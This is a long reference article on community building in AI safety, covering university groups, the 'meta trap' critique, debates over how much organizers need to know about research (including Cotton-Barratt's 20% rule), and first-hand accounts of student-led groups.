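# Generalists as community organizers in AI safety, and how much organizers need to know about the work itself

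## What community building and the meta trap are

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The number of people working on it full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. Many of the newcomers came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. University student groups were one of the main ways in.

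Around 2022, many capable students who had come to AI safety through effective altruism began running those groups instead of going into research or policy. Critics complained that groups whose leaders knew little about the subject mostly produced more group leaders. People have argued since then about how much organizers need to know about the work they recruit for.

### Object-level work and meta work

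Object-level work, or direct work, is work on the problem itself. A researcher who tests whether a language model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation is doing object-level work. Meta work aims to increase or improve object-level work through activities such as recruiting, training and fundraising. If that researcher first heard of the problem in a reading group run by a student, the student was doing meta work.

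Community building is the part of meta work that finds, teaches and connects people, often through student or city groups. When it serves a single research field, people call it field-building. 80,000 Hours uses the term broadly, including writing a curriculum, managing researchers, making grants and running a shared office, but most of the dispute is about the students and recent graduates who run groups.

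The two kinds of work overlap. A professor who publishes alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and trains a dozen doctoral students does both, though 80,000 Hours adds that an academic with little interest in mentoring will not develop much talent.

An organizer runs a group and its events, paid or unpaid. A facilitator leads the discussion in a reading group, and in a small group the same student often does both jobs. A generalist is a capable person without specialist research or policy training, suited to operations, management or organizing. Field-building has long seemed a good fit for generalists. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining 80,000 Hours, advises, "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

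### What a university group does

The number of AI safety groups at universities grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide that collects the opinions of organizers from 13 of them. Many began inside effective altruism groups and later became more independent.

Newcomers usually start with an introductory fellowship, a reading group that lasts several weeks. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST, formerly HAIST) runs one every semester and every summer. Its eight-week *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* covers forecasts of AI progress, how companies train language models and how that training can fail, research into the inner workings of neural networks, and current plans for making very capable systems safe. According to the group's own guide, cohorts meet in person for two hours, usually around dinner, and alternate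 between reading and discussing. The group selects among its applicants, and people with AI safety research experience lead the cohorts.

The word "fellowship" is confusing because introductory fellowships usually pay nothing and are not research posts. A research placement is a mentored research post or program, such as a research fellowship or an internship. MATS, one of the best-known research placements in the field, began as a part-time project of Stanford students, so a student group can sometimes grow into a much more substantial program.

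Outside the fellowship, organizers talk one-to-one with promising students about their plans, point them to courses and openings, and introduce them to people in the field. They also take members on retreats, often with a few working researchers. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes several groups that reserve retreats, advanced reading groups and research projects for members, and finishing the introductory fellowship is a common minimum for membership. About 15 organizers at a workshop also voted on how to run a group. All of them wanted social events every week or two. They voted nine to two for reading the texts during the session instead of assigning them beforehand, and nine to two for accepting fewer than half of the applicants to the introductory program.

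Groups that tried doing research themselves had mixed success at best, and the organizers generally preferred to send members to outside programs with proper mentors. People therefore typically pass through a group, and any good it does shows up later and elsewhere, when a former member takes a research placement or a policy job. This makes the group's work hard to measure from the inside.

A few students usually run an entire university group alongside their degrees. They eventually graduate, and the organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* listed succession as a significant challenge. 80,000 Hours also warns that these groups easily fall apart without strong organizers.

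Organizers can now get outside support. Pathfinder, a program for student organizers run by the field-building organization Kairos, offers mentors and money for expenses that range from computing power to pizza. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend for the time they spend running a group, as *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains. The program is still running, and Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* sought mentors to support student organizers through the autumn semester of 2026.

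### The multiplier argument and the meta trap

The argument for recruiting is that a person who goes into AI safety research adds one career to the field, while a person who spends the same effort bringing in two equally able friends adds two. The argument holds only if the friends are as able and would not have joined anyway.

80,000 Hours illustrates the point with BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate scales directly with it. The figure of nearly 1,000 is hard to reconcile with the guide's count of "over a thousand" people in the entire field in 2025,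 so the two numbers may be based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

In 2015 effective altruists gave the name "meta trap" to the state of a movement that becomes good at growing but does little of the work it grew for. One worry was that long chains of meta work could fail at any link. For example, a donor pays an employee to find mentors, the mentors advise new student groups, the groups recruit students, and the students eventually give money to effective charities. If each of these five links has an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Another worry was that if groups teach recruits that starting more groups is the best thing anyone can do, the chain never reaches the charities and the movement does nothing but recruit. The people who raised these worries did not think effective altruism had reached that point.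 One reply estimated that meta work took under 5% of the movement's resources and argued that it looked more popular than it was because its keenest supporters were also the most likely to turn up at meetings and online.

In 2022, critics made the same argument against student groups, but about careers instead of donations. The trap is harder to spot with careers, because the date and amount of a donation are known, while a recruit may need years of study before anyone can tell whether they will do useful research.

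### Three meanings of object-level expertise

Critics of the groups often said that organizers lacked object-level expertise. The term can refer to any of three abilities, and people on opposite sides of the dispute sometimes mean different ones.

Knowing about AI safety work can mean three things. The first is being able to do it, for example to design an experiment on a model, find the flaw in a proof, or draft a workable rule for AI companies. The second is being able to explain and judge it. A facilitator who can do this can answer a sceptical computer science student whose objection is not in the readings, and can tell a strong paper from a weak one. The third is knowing what the work currently needs, such as whether research teams are short of engineers, project leads, or people to run an office.

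These abilities often occur together, but not always. A doctoral student may do excellent research in one area of the field without knowing whom its organizations are trying to hire. A grantmaker who talks to research leads every month may know this but be unable to reproduce any of their results.

In 2022, *There is no separate community building track* argued against treating community building and direct work as separate camps. In the discussion of the post, a participant who worked on the effective altruism movement's online forum described spending a week on eliciting latent knowledge, the technical problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and wondered whether that week had made the forum any better. Reading technical papers had mostly helped the participant make short videos about obscure theorems. The participant suggested that being able to say what keeps the field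 from having better theorems might be more useful than being able to find the flaw in one. The answer was that spending half a week on the problem and half a week asking people whether progress on it would help anything would serve that purpose better.

The three abilities also take different amounts of effort to acquire. Learning to do research takes years, and requiring this of every organizer would exclude most undergraduates. A diligent student can learn to explain the main arguments in months. Knowledge of what the field needs comes largely from talking to people who work in it, and it goes out of date. 80,000 Hours asks field-builders for "technical fluency", by which it means a grasp of the basics without expertise in any one topic, a modest version of the ability to explain and judge. It adds that people with more technical skill find it easier to reach other technical people.

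Jobs within a group also require different abilities. A facilitator needs to explain the material every week. An organizer who decides which programs to run and where to send members relies more on knowing what the field needs, and anyone who supervises a research project should be able to do research. So it can be true both that organizers need expertise and that they do not need to be researchers.

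### Five symptoms

Observable signs show whether a group has fallen into the meta trap. The list below is this reference's own summary of the critics' complaints.

1. Recruits mostly become recruiters.
2. Leaders cannot explain or judge the work for which they recruit.
3. The group counts its success in growth.
4. Able people stay in organizing and do not build skills.
5. The group puts off the people most wanted for research.

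None of these is damning in small amounts. A group whose organizers graduate every year has to turn some members into organizers or close, so the useful measures are the share of recruits who go on to organize and whether they later move on to something else. Counting attendance is reasonable in a group's first year, when no member has had time to start a career. It becomes a problem when the group starts making decisions based on the count, because free dinners and looser admission can raise sign-ups whether or not anyone later does any research.

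The complaint about able people who stay in organizing is about skilling up, meaning time spent learning the subject or building career skills rather than organizing. The 80,000 Hours guide gives this complaint some support, though it otherwise promotes the career. 80,000 Hours says that field-builders tend to work across many areas at a shallow level, and that people move from direct work into field-building more easily than the other way. But it also credits the job with fast promotion, a wide network, and lasting social and entrepreneurial skills. An organizer who never learns machine learning may still be learning to run an organization. Whether that counts as a symptom of the meta trap depends on what the person could otherwise have done and on what the field is short of.

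The complaint that community building puts off good people is the hardest to check, because those people don't appear in a group's records. 80,000 Hours thinks the most capable members of an audience may be the easiest to discourage, as they often have high standards and good alternatives. It also thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but it admits that those who never got involved are hard to survey. Neither claim is supported by much data.

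Unlike the other symptoms, having leaders who cannot explain the work is itself a lack of knowledge. Putting a well-informed organizer in charge removes this symptom by definition, which doesn't show that the group's results have improved. A fair test of whether knowledge helps has to use the other four symptoms: where recruits go, what the group counts, what becomes of its organizers, and who stays away.

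The two questions to answer from the evidence are why so many generalists became organizers, and whether the symptoms changed where people with more knowledge of the work took over.

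## Arguments about how much organizers need to know

In the 2022 dispute about how much organizers need to know, people relied mostly on arguments about the job and on the experience of those who did it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, argued that community builders should know a good deal about direct work. Several people who ran large community-building projects replied that they had managed with less knowledge.

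### The case against a separate camp

Cotton-Barratt argued against the view, which he thought some people held, that each person should commit to either direct work or community building. The view is attractive because specialists usually do better than people who divide their time. He thought this reasoning failed here, since the communities being built serve a complicated purpose.

He gave vegan catering for an event as an example of a job without this difficulty. The caterer doesn't need to know what the event is for, because whoever places the order can easily pass on the relevant facts. An organizer makes many small decisions that nobody can specify in advance, such as whom to invite back, which objection to discuss for another half hour, and whether to point a physics student towards research or policy. Good decisions depend on knowing what researchers and policy people are doing and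 what they lack, and an organizer who talks mostly to other organizers won't learn this.

He expected better knowledge to significantly improve most community building, and in some cases to turn it from harmful to beneficial. He did not list the harms, but others have. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, warned that programs can misrepresent key ideas to broad audiences, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. Bergal makes grants for such programs at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours adds that a field-builder can persuade someone to do less useful work than they otherwise would have. Ignorance leads fairly directly to misrepresentation and bad career advice, but it is only one cause of the other harms, since a well-informed organizer can still alienate people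 or back the wrong person.

Bergal believes the benefits have substantially outweighed the harms, and expects most efforts by "thoughtful, high-context individuals" to do a lot of good. Her condition is close to Cotton-Barratt's. It is unclear from this condition how to judge the student groups of 2022, since the complaint about them was that their leaders had little context.

Cotton-Barratt also pointed to the movement's best introductory writing, naming *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on risks to humanity's survival; *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. All three authors knew the subject deeply, and he doubted that outreach specialists would have produced anything as good. These examples are better evidence about writers than about organizers. A reading group that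 assigns *The Precipice* relies on Ord's knowledge, and its facilitator needs to know enough to discuss the book, which is much less than Ord needed to know to write it.

Another participant opposed a professional class of community builders because they feared the power it would have. It could control who gets in and enforce its own norms, as this participant believed human resources departments had done in companies and universities. Political activists could then take it over. Teaching organizers more about AI safety wouldn't remove that risk, because well-informed recruiters can be gatekeepers too.

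### The 20% rule and its exceptions

Cotton-Barratt proposed, as a very rough rule of thumb, that community builders spend at least a fifth of their working hours "obsessing over the details" of what direct work needs. They could do this by reading, asking researchers what holds them up, or trying some direct work themselves. The rule mainly concerns one of the three kinds of object-level expertise, knowing what the work currently needs, and being able to do the work is one way to learn this.

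The 20% could be a day a week, ten weeks a year or one year in five, though he advised against a cycle longer than five years because knowledge goes stale. He thought the share should probably be higher early in a career. He admitted that the number was a guess. He found 12% or 30% plausible but would have been very sceptical of 2% or 80%.

Cotton-Barratt thought some work does not require detailed views about what the field needs. He included organizations that teach people to take differences of scale seriously, which he counted as education. He also included bringing AI researchers together to read science fiction, because that community is not meant to produce direct work. He made the same exception for professionals such as lawyers, caterers, and software engineers who build features that somebody else has chosen.

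These exceptions could cover a lot. In a later reply, Cotton-Barratt also counted telling people that a community exists and what its basic principles are as education, and a manager from 80,000 Hours remarked that most of that organization's work would then qualify. An introductory fellowship is harder to classify because it teaches, but its organizers also choose among applicants and steer the best of them towards particular careers. Cotton-Barratt said that people who decide how a fellowship runs from week to week, after somebody else has decided to run one, might spend less than 20% of their time on the needs of direct work, but he would not be happy with less than 10%. A student who founds a group usually decides both whether to run a fellowship and how to run it.

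Participants disagreed about how many community builders make such choices. One guessed that 25% to 70% of them were not trying to decide what kind of community building should happen. Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps more than 90% of the jobs people usually have in mind involve a significant number of these choices. He eventually suggested a better version of his claim, in which the share of time rises with the importance of a person's decisions. He also changed "track" to "camp" in his title after readers objected that community-building careers plainly existed.

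Emma Williamson, who had assessed community-building grants, argued that university organizers should spend less than half of their organizing time on marketing and routine operations, and the rest on skilling up. She roughly estimated that most of them were far from this. Cotton-Barratt then called spending more than half on skilling up a very reasonable default for student organizers, but a bit too much for professionals later in their careers.

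### Replies from people who ran community building

Claire Zabel, a community-building grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that she had once agreed with Cotton-Barratt more than she did now. She thought it was somewhere between helpful and necessary for people who recruit through conversation to understand the direct work substantially better than their listeners do, and to impress them. But she said many other kinds of very valuable community building required little of this knowledge. She also thought that people who praised keeping up with research sometimes meant the general benefits of being well informed and practised at hard problems, which don't depend on following the latest alignment papers.

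She estimated the useful share of her own time at 5–10%. Most of her grant decisions were too crude for finer knowledge of AI safety to change them. When she asked researchers whom they wanted on their teams, they kept saying very smart, hardworking people who understood the goals and had exceptional talent in a field like mathematics or computer science. Their answers rarely varied with their research agendas.

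Zabel spent several years on Open Philanthropy's strategy for preventing pandemics and formed detailed views of her own, but she never went as deep on AI. Her detailed views on pandemics did not help much with broader questions about community building. She thought she would have done about as well by picking people to trust and catching up with them every six months, which was closer to what she did for AI.

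This is the best first-hand evidence against the 20% rule, but Zabel was in an unusual position. She had spent a lot of time early on comparing causes and working out whom to trust, and she thought most people who skipped that step were making an important mistake. She also knew many people in direct work socially and acknowledged that she might be absorbing more than she noticed. Cotton-Barratt replied that she had access to particularly good people, so others could not count on learning as quickly. He added that she might be asking too narrow a question. Research leads can easily describe the person they want to hire, but a funder also has to know who could start a good new team and which areas nobody is working on. A student at a university without any AI safety researchers has none of Zabel's advantages and would learn much less in 5–10% of their time.

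The manager from 80,000 Hours agreed with much of what Zabel wrote. Spending 3–5% of the time talking to key people in direct work had seemed very useful, and the manager regretted doing too little of it after the pandemic stopped in-person conferences. Besides these meetings, many staff learned about the subject on the job, when they wrote a profile of a problem or prepared to interview a researcher, and a number of them probably spent 20% or more of their time learning in total. The manager objected to 20% as a separate side project, because focus and momentum matter for productivity and many useful projects needed only good execution. The manager also thought that experience in marketing, public speaking or operations could be worth as much in a new hire as experience of direct work.

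The manager preferred that people spend a few years early on in an object-level field before turning to community building, or that staff spend 10% of their time on their own projects. Cotton-Barratt agreed that these were better first steps than a 20% rule for professional staff, so their practical advice was similar.

The participant who had spent a week on eliciting latent knowledge, to see whether it would improve the movement's online forum, distinguished learning about the work from pursuing a career in it. The founders of the delivery company DoorDash made deliveries themselves to understand their product, and it probably helped them, but nobody would say they were pursuing careers as drivers. On this view, an organizer who studies research is paying attention to customers and still has a separate job. The comparison implies that organizers should learn about the work, but suggests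 that a modest amount of direct experience may be enough.

People who worked on LessWrong, an online forum focused strongly on AI alignment, put more weight on expertise. One thought the most likely reason for failing to steer the site towards a large impact was never having been an alignment researcher. Another had tried hard to follow the alignment literature and said this had turned out to be really important for the site's strategy. They doubted that a forum's staff could leave judgments about strategy to anyone else, because nobody else knew enough about what each feature would do.

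All of these people were judging their own work, and none could compare it with how they would have done knowing more or less, but their reports fit the revised rule reasonably well. The LessWrong staff were choosing what a research community would read and discuss, while Zabel was mostly deciding which outreach projects to fund.

### What an hour of study costs

The 80,000 Hours manager argued that spending 20% of the week on study can be a larger commitment than it sounds. Staff in a larger team have meetings, email and colleagues to look after, and may have only 30–60% of the week free for their most important task, with senior staff at the lower end. If the study hours come out of that time, they take up a third to two thirds of it.

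To justify the time it takes, study has to raise a person's hourly output enough that they get as much done as before. Let f be the share of the week free for the main task and t the share spent on study. The time left for the main task is f − t, so the person has to produce f/(f − t) times as much per hour, a rise of 1/(1 − t/f) − 1.

| Share of the week spent on study (t) | Rise that breaks even if f = 60% | Rise that breaks even if f = 30% |
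|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 200% |

A busy senior manager would have to become three times as productive to justify a 20% share, and no one in the discussion claimed a gain that large. A 5% share requires only modest gains, which may be why people who ran organizations settled on figures near 5%.

Cotton-Barratt guessed that if 80,000 Hours doubled its knowledge of object-level priorities without spending any time on it, its impact would rise by about 30%. He later gave a range of 20% to 100%. The manager thought that a 30% gain for 10% of the time was only a so-so use of attention, and that managers should look for projects that could, for example, triple a program. By the formula, spending that 10% would leave someone with 60% of the week free about 8% ahead, and someone with 30% free about 13% behind. The break-even point is about 43% free. This assumes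 that 10% of the week is enough to double an organization's knowledge, which nobody tried to show.

The formula also assumes that study displaces only the main task. If meetings and email shrank in proportion, a 20% share for study would require a rise of only 25%, whatever the value of f. Learning that is part of the job, as when an interviewer reads a guest's papers, displaces even less work. Knowledge also lasts for a while. One participant suggested that new community builders begin with about six months of intensive object-level work. Over five years, that is 10% of their time, and it comes before they have a program to run.

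More seriously, the calculation leaves out the possibility of harm. It assumes that the program is already worthwhile and that study only adds to its value. If an uninformed program leaves the field worse off, then taking hours away from it loses nothing, and the break-even figures are meaningless.

The formula also doesn't account for who responds. The 80,000 Hours manager had expected the worry to be that uninformed outreach could lose the few exceptional people, and with them something like 90% of the long-term impact. Cotton-Barratt thought 90% was a stretch, partly because 80,000 Hours could send unusual people to other introductions. A student group may be the only introduction to AI safety on its campus, in which case it has fewer alternatives to offer them.

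People who already do AI safety work can help with organizing without having to study the field first. Cotton-Barratt suggested that researchers give talks, mentor newcomers, and meet promising people whom organizers refer to them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a similar point in Bergal's 2026 case for capacity building. He agreed that the field does too little capacity building, and added that people doing object-level work should spend a larger fraction of their time on it. This takes time away from research, so it makes most sense for tasks that need an expert, like answering a sceptical student's hardest questions, and little sense for logistics such as booking rooms.

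### A student's choice between organizing and research

Professional community builders were deciding how to divide a working week, but students face a larger choice because a year spent running a group may delay their start in research. One critic of proposals for AI safety groups argued that the field needed useful contributors more than it needed interested people, and that the groups would slow down the students who were closest to contributing.

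Trevor Levin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022) examined the usual multiplier argument for community building. Someone who spends 5% of a career on it seems to break even by producing only 0.05 "you-equivalents", or one twentieth of a recruit as good as themselves. Levin thought this bar too low. A few people account for most of the impact in research, so three recruits could still add up to less than 0.05 of a very able organizer. Levin also thought the year the organizer gives up is more valuable than it looks.

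If a career has a fixed end, a student who starts research a year later loses the final year, when they would have been most productive, not the first. Levin estimated that the final year of a policy career accounts for 10–20% of its total impact. He assumed about 20 years until very powerful AI and about four promotions in that time, each of which triples a person's impact. If those 20 years are split into five equal stages, the final year accounts for about 17% of the total. He thought research careers might have less of their impact concentrated at the end.

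Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that this was too high because nobody knows when such AI will arrive. He assumed a 5% chance each year that it arrives and makes further effort moot, with productivity growing 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level. A year's delay then reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. By this estimate, even without counting any recruits, a year of organizing makes up for the loss if it makes the student about 7% more productive afterwards or helps them find a career that is 7% better. Todd thought this might be pretty achievable.

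Levin also suggested a unit for comparing the two sides, the "quality-adjusted AI safety research year", which he jokingly shortened to QuASaR. It weights each year of research by its quality, so the student's lost year can be compared with the recruits' future years.

As an invented example of the comparison, suppose that a student delays research by a year to run a group with 30 participants, that anyone who enters research because of the group stays for ten years, and that these recruits are on average half as good as an ordinary research scientist. Each percentage point that the group adds to each participant's chance of entering research is then worth 30 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5 years of an ordinary research scientist's work.

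| Points added to each participant's chance of entering research | Units gained from recruits | Net result if the student's lost year is worth 1 unit | Net result if it is worth 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |

The added chance determines the result for all but the most exceptional students. An organizer can count participants and make a sensible guess at the length of a career, but cannot observe what the participants would have done without the group. Plausible values range from almost zero, at a university where keen students would have found the field online anyway, to several percentage points. Estimates of BlueDot's impact depend on a similar assumption.

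Recruits' quality matters as much as the added chance, and organizers' knowledge may affect quality more. An average of 0.5 could mean that every recruit is half as good as an ordinary scientist, or that one in twenty is worth ten ordinary scientists and the rest contribute nothing. In the second case, a group that bores or irritates the one exceptional student loses the whole gain, even if attendance hardly changes. Levin thought that a large part of a community builder's job was to notice when someone made an interesting remark about alignment, which takes at least a basic working knowledge of the research. He also thought that groups attract people who enjoy what the members spend their time on, so a group that mostly discusses outreach will attract people who like discussing outreach.

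The case for the student doing their own research is stronger if recruits have less time to do useful work. If recruits have three years of useful work left instead of ten, each percentage point is worth 0.45 units, and the one-point case in the table becomes a loss. In 2026, one reader of Bergal's essay thought that perhaps half of the people who started studying or working on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, had done useful work within a year of getting involved. Another reader observed that much of the field's work isn't research, and the objection is weaker for policy and communications.

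Levin concluded that students with good reason to think themselves exceptionally promising should usually work on their own research. He thought that others, especially at a top university, could well accomplish more by organizing. Few students know which description fits them. Levin believed that many underrated themselves because they mistook other people's fluency for superior intelligence, when a couple of weeks of focused effort would teach them the same vocabulary. In 2022 he therefore advised students to try technical research for a few months before ruling it out. By May 2023 he thought that most people early in their careers should aim for AI governance instead, because policy work now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so, though he still stood by much of his earlier reasoning.

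There is also evidence that a simple rule in favour of one's own research would have harmed the field. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in Bergal's essay that a heuristic against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity", given how much research the program went on to help produce. MATS may be an unrepresentative example, though, because student projects that took a year of somebody's time and then closed are harder to remember.

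Organizing and research also compete less than the example implies. Organizers learn technical material by leading discussions about it, and Levin agreed that each activity could make a person better at the other. He wanted groups with a core of committed students to have some of them organize while others concentrated on learning. MIT's effective altruism group did this once it had enough organizers.

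One person who replied to Williamson went further and proposed that two or three students in each group make outreach their main focus. They argued that someone who spends 15 hours a week on outreach probably achieves more than three times as much as someone who spends five, and that many of the organizers who had brought in the most people had concentrated on it. Another participant agreed but thought the advantage was small, and suggested leaving mass publicity to full-time professionals who have had years to learn what the field needs. Students could then talk sincerely about their own studies, with less risk that the group would look like a pyramid scheme. Splitting up the roles is harder in new groups, where somebody has to recruit before there is anyone to share the work with. One student who chose to build skills instead of organizing, partly because they doubted that many others would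 be interested, later regretted it.

### Talent development instead of community building

Jonas Vollmer, who has run funds and programs in effective altruism, proposed changing the aim of the work from "community building" to "talent development", because the usual term sounded inward-looking, as though the community were an end in itself. One reader liked the new term because it made it harder to become confused about one's own goals.

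Vollmer suggested asking whether a program would still make sense if effective altruism did not exist. A course that teaches people to reason about evidence or write clear policy memos would pass this test, but a series of dinners that mainly brings more people to the next series would not. He also wanted programs to cover subjects outside the movement's usual concerns, such as optimal taxation and cybersecurity, to sharpen participants' reasoning and make them less insular.

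Vollmer also preferred questions about the world, such as how likely a pandemic that kills everyone is this century, to questions about what respected people think, such as what probability Toby Ord gives it. A reader objected that many newcomers are nowhere near ready to make such estimates and do better to start with the experts' answers. Vollmer replied that making one's own guess, with the help of other people's arguments, was even more useful than having a good estimate. He conceded that the other approach had some merit.

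An organizer who takes his side of this argument needs to be able to explain and judge the material. An hour's reading is enough to report Ord's number, but helping a student find the weak step in their own estimate requires some understanding of how pandemics spread or, in an AI safety group, how training a model can go wrong.

Talent development also makes that understanding easier to acquire. In the break-even calculation, study takes time from the organizer's main task. But if the group's main activity is learning, the organizer can study a paper while preparing to discuss it with members. Williamson similarly recommended that organizers of university groups work out what would be most useful for their own development, such as a research report or a forecasting contest, and invite others to join in.

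Her critics pointed out that this suits some members better than others. A newcomer who attends a discussion of a specialized report has no background for it and may not come back, and several newcomers at once can spoil the session for everyone else. The critics suggested teaching newcomers the background in one-to-one conversations, but this involves some of the work that the organizer had hoped to avoid.

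Vollmer did not expect better metrics to settle whether such programs succeed. He thought much of the value lay in passing on a culture that had produced good results in the past, and that the same person could have much more or less impact depending on the culture around them. In his view, metrics of talent would systematically miss culture because it is so hard to measure. Since culture responds to incentives, he wanted people to be very careful about what earns funding, online approval and admission to events.

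## First-hand accounts of groups led by inexperienced students

Several people have described from experience how organizers of student groups actually spent their time, mostly in accounts from 2022 and 2023. They had led such groups, assessed them for funders or decided to stay away from them. Most wrote about general effective altruism groups, since separate AI safety groups were only just starting, but the general groups often steered their members towards AI safety.

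### How organizing became the default

Emma Williamson wanted student organizers to spend at least half of their time skilling up. She had introduced herself on the movement's forum, under the username emma-w1, as a Stanford student with a full-time organizing grant for the summer. From September 2021 she usually led the assessment of applications from local and university groups at a community-building fund, according to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May-August 2021* grant report. She wrote her 2022 criticism in a personal capacity.

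In her account, the most promising students often get the most involved in a group, and the most involved students become its organizers. They spend their hours on posters, club fairs, emails and introductory conversations, and have little time left to study a problem or try out a career. They end up without the skills for other work, so they continue in community building by default.

Recruits repeat the pattern because they copy the people who brought them in. If those people spend their time promoting the group, recruits conclude that promotion is what members do. Williamson thought this attitude spread through a group more easily than knowledge of the problems. Heavy promotion also drives away students who dislike proselytizing, including some who would have brought expertise, so the remaining members have fewer people to learn from.

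This explains two symptoms of the meta trap, recruits who become recruiters and organizers who don't build skills, without assuming bad faith. Its weak point is that Williamson had no data on what happens after university. One reader suggested that students tend to concentrate on outreach while they are surrounded by other students, and that many move on to building skills or direct work when they graduate.

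Williamson estimated that over 60% of organizers spent more than 70–80% of their effective altruism time on marketing in a given semester. At that level, someone who does ten hours of marketing a week spends only another 2.5 to 4.5 hours learning. She based the estimate on informal conversations in which organizers took about five minutes to work out their own share, which for one of them was 90%. She did not report how many people she had asked, and she hoped someone would do a more thorough study.

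She also defined marketing very broadly, to include running fellowships, one-to-one outreach, finding venues and emailing speakers as well as advertising. Preparing an event counted as skilling up only if the organizer learned a lot about a useful subject along the way. One reader objected that most of the harms she listed, such as seeming pushy, come from advertising and not from organizing a talk or a reading group, and doubted that 60% of organizers spent 70–80% of their time on advertising alone. The estimate is therefore better evidence that organizers had little time to study than that they were pushy.

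The percentages also leave out the rest of a student's week. A founder of Yale's effective altruism group was surprised that Williamson hadn't mentioned classes. Classes had taken far more of the founder's time than the group had, and had taught them negotiation, writing and programming. A computer science student who spends all their organizing time on logistics may still be learning from classes most of what a research career requires.

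Other readers thought the criticism applied mainly to established groups. A new group needs perhaps three or more seriously committed members before they can teach one another, and someone has to find them. One reader thought a group's only committed member might be right to spend 90% of their time on necessary tasks such as emails, one-to-one conversations and buying food. Another wanted organizers to market the group only until they had built a core group, and then turn to learning.

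Organizing can also build skills. One reader pointed out that handling a group's dull administrative work shows that someone is conscientious, which any employer values. Williamson agreed that organizers gain leadership experience and get quick feedback on how they manage people, but she still worried that too many people were going into operations and community building without developing other abilities.

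One organizer described the opposite outcome, in which a student group on biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks) fizzled out because its core members had built up their skills and moved to direct work. The organizer considered this "not a bad outcome", though a funder who counted active groups would have recorded it as a loss.

### From newcomer to president at Columbia

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Dave Banerjee (2023) describes how he became a group leader. He took the introductory fellowship of Columbia University's effective altruism group in the spring of his first year. When he asked how to get more involved, the organizers told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for movement builders. Three months after he first got involved, the movement paid for him to fly to both.

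He had about 30 one-to-one conversations at the conference. At the retreat, people discussed ideas he had never heard of, and he mostly nodded. Almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. He became president of the Columbia group shortly afterwards and held the post for a year.

Banerjee regretted how he had treated participants in a fellowship he led. In the final week he asked them which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He later thought he should have helped those two examine their reasons. Instead he pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and the group's advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the others.

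Several readers disagreed that the two students must have reasoned badly. One asked whether people need a background in climate science to decide that climate change matters most. Another thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that a better test was whether the students could give their reasons in their own words. An organizer needs some knowledge of the arguments to apply this test, because someone who knows only the standard phrases can't easily tell whether a student understands the reasons or is just repeating them.

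Banerjee's neglect of the other three participants is stronger evidence that he steered the group. Even if he changed nobody's mind, a group that invests only in members who favour AI safety will gradually come to consist of them. This also fits his own suspicion that he had overestimated the influence of facilitators, and that people who became highly engaged had mostly held similar views beforehand. If so, the group selected people who already agreed more than it changed anyone's views.

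He also held a retreat for newcomers from Columbia and three other universities, partly because he felt all good community builders did so. He knew that convincing people wasn't necessarily the goal, but felt he had failed when none of them took up the movement's ideas. He was paid what he called an "outrageous" amount to lead the group, and said the money had not made him take the role more seriously.

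Banerjee admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended. Most of his evidence came from Columbia, and the rest from conversations with organizers at other selective American universities. One reader reported an almost identical experience after restarting the group at their own university. The reader was also certain they could have got funding by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety, but they never tried, so this isn't evidence of how funders behaved.

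The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied that her team had been tracking these problems. The team most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. It tested applicants with counterarguments in interviews and told unsuccessful ones to learn the common arguments before running a group. It accepted some people who lacked this understanding if they knew what they didn't understand. So by 2023 at least one organization that supports student groups was screening organizers for the ability to explain and judge the ideas, and often found it missing.

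### The people whom groups put off

Columbia's group attracted Banerjee at first but later disillusioned him. Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) focuses instead on people who never joined, and begins with five examples. Hawking worried that groups were driving away the people the movement needed most. Organizers' knowing more about the subject would clearly have helped in only one of the five cases.

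| Person | What kept them away | Would a better-informed organizer have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking | The group advertised bookable walks with a committee member, which felt like the approach of a student religious society | Probably not |
| A friend in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends | An introductory talk and the movement's reputation suggested that nobody could half-join | Probably not |
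| A friend at another university | The organizers thanked him for his objections, gave no satisfying reply, and built on the disputed claims anyway | Yes |
| A friend with an offer from a trading firm | He regarded the movement as a cult, apparently without having attended an event | No |
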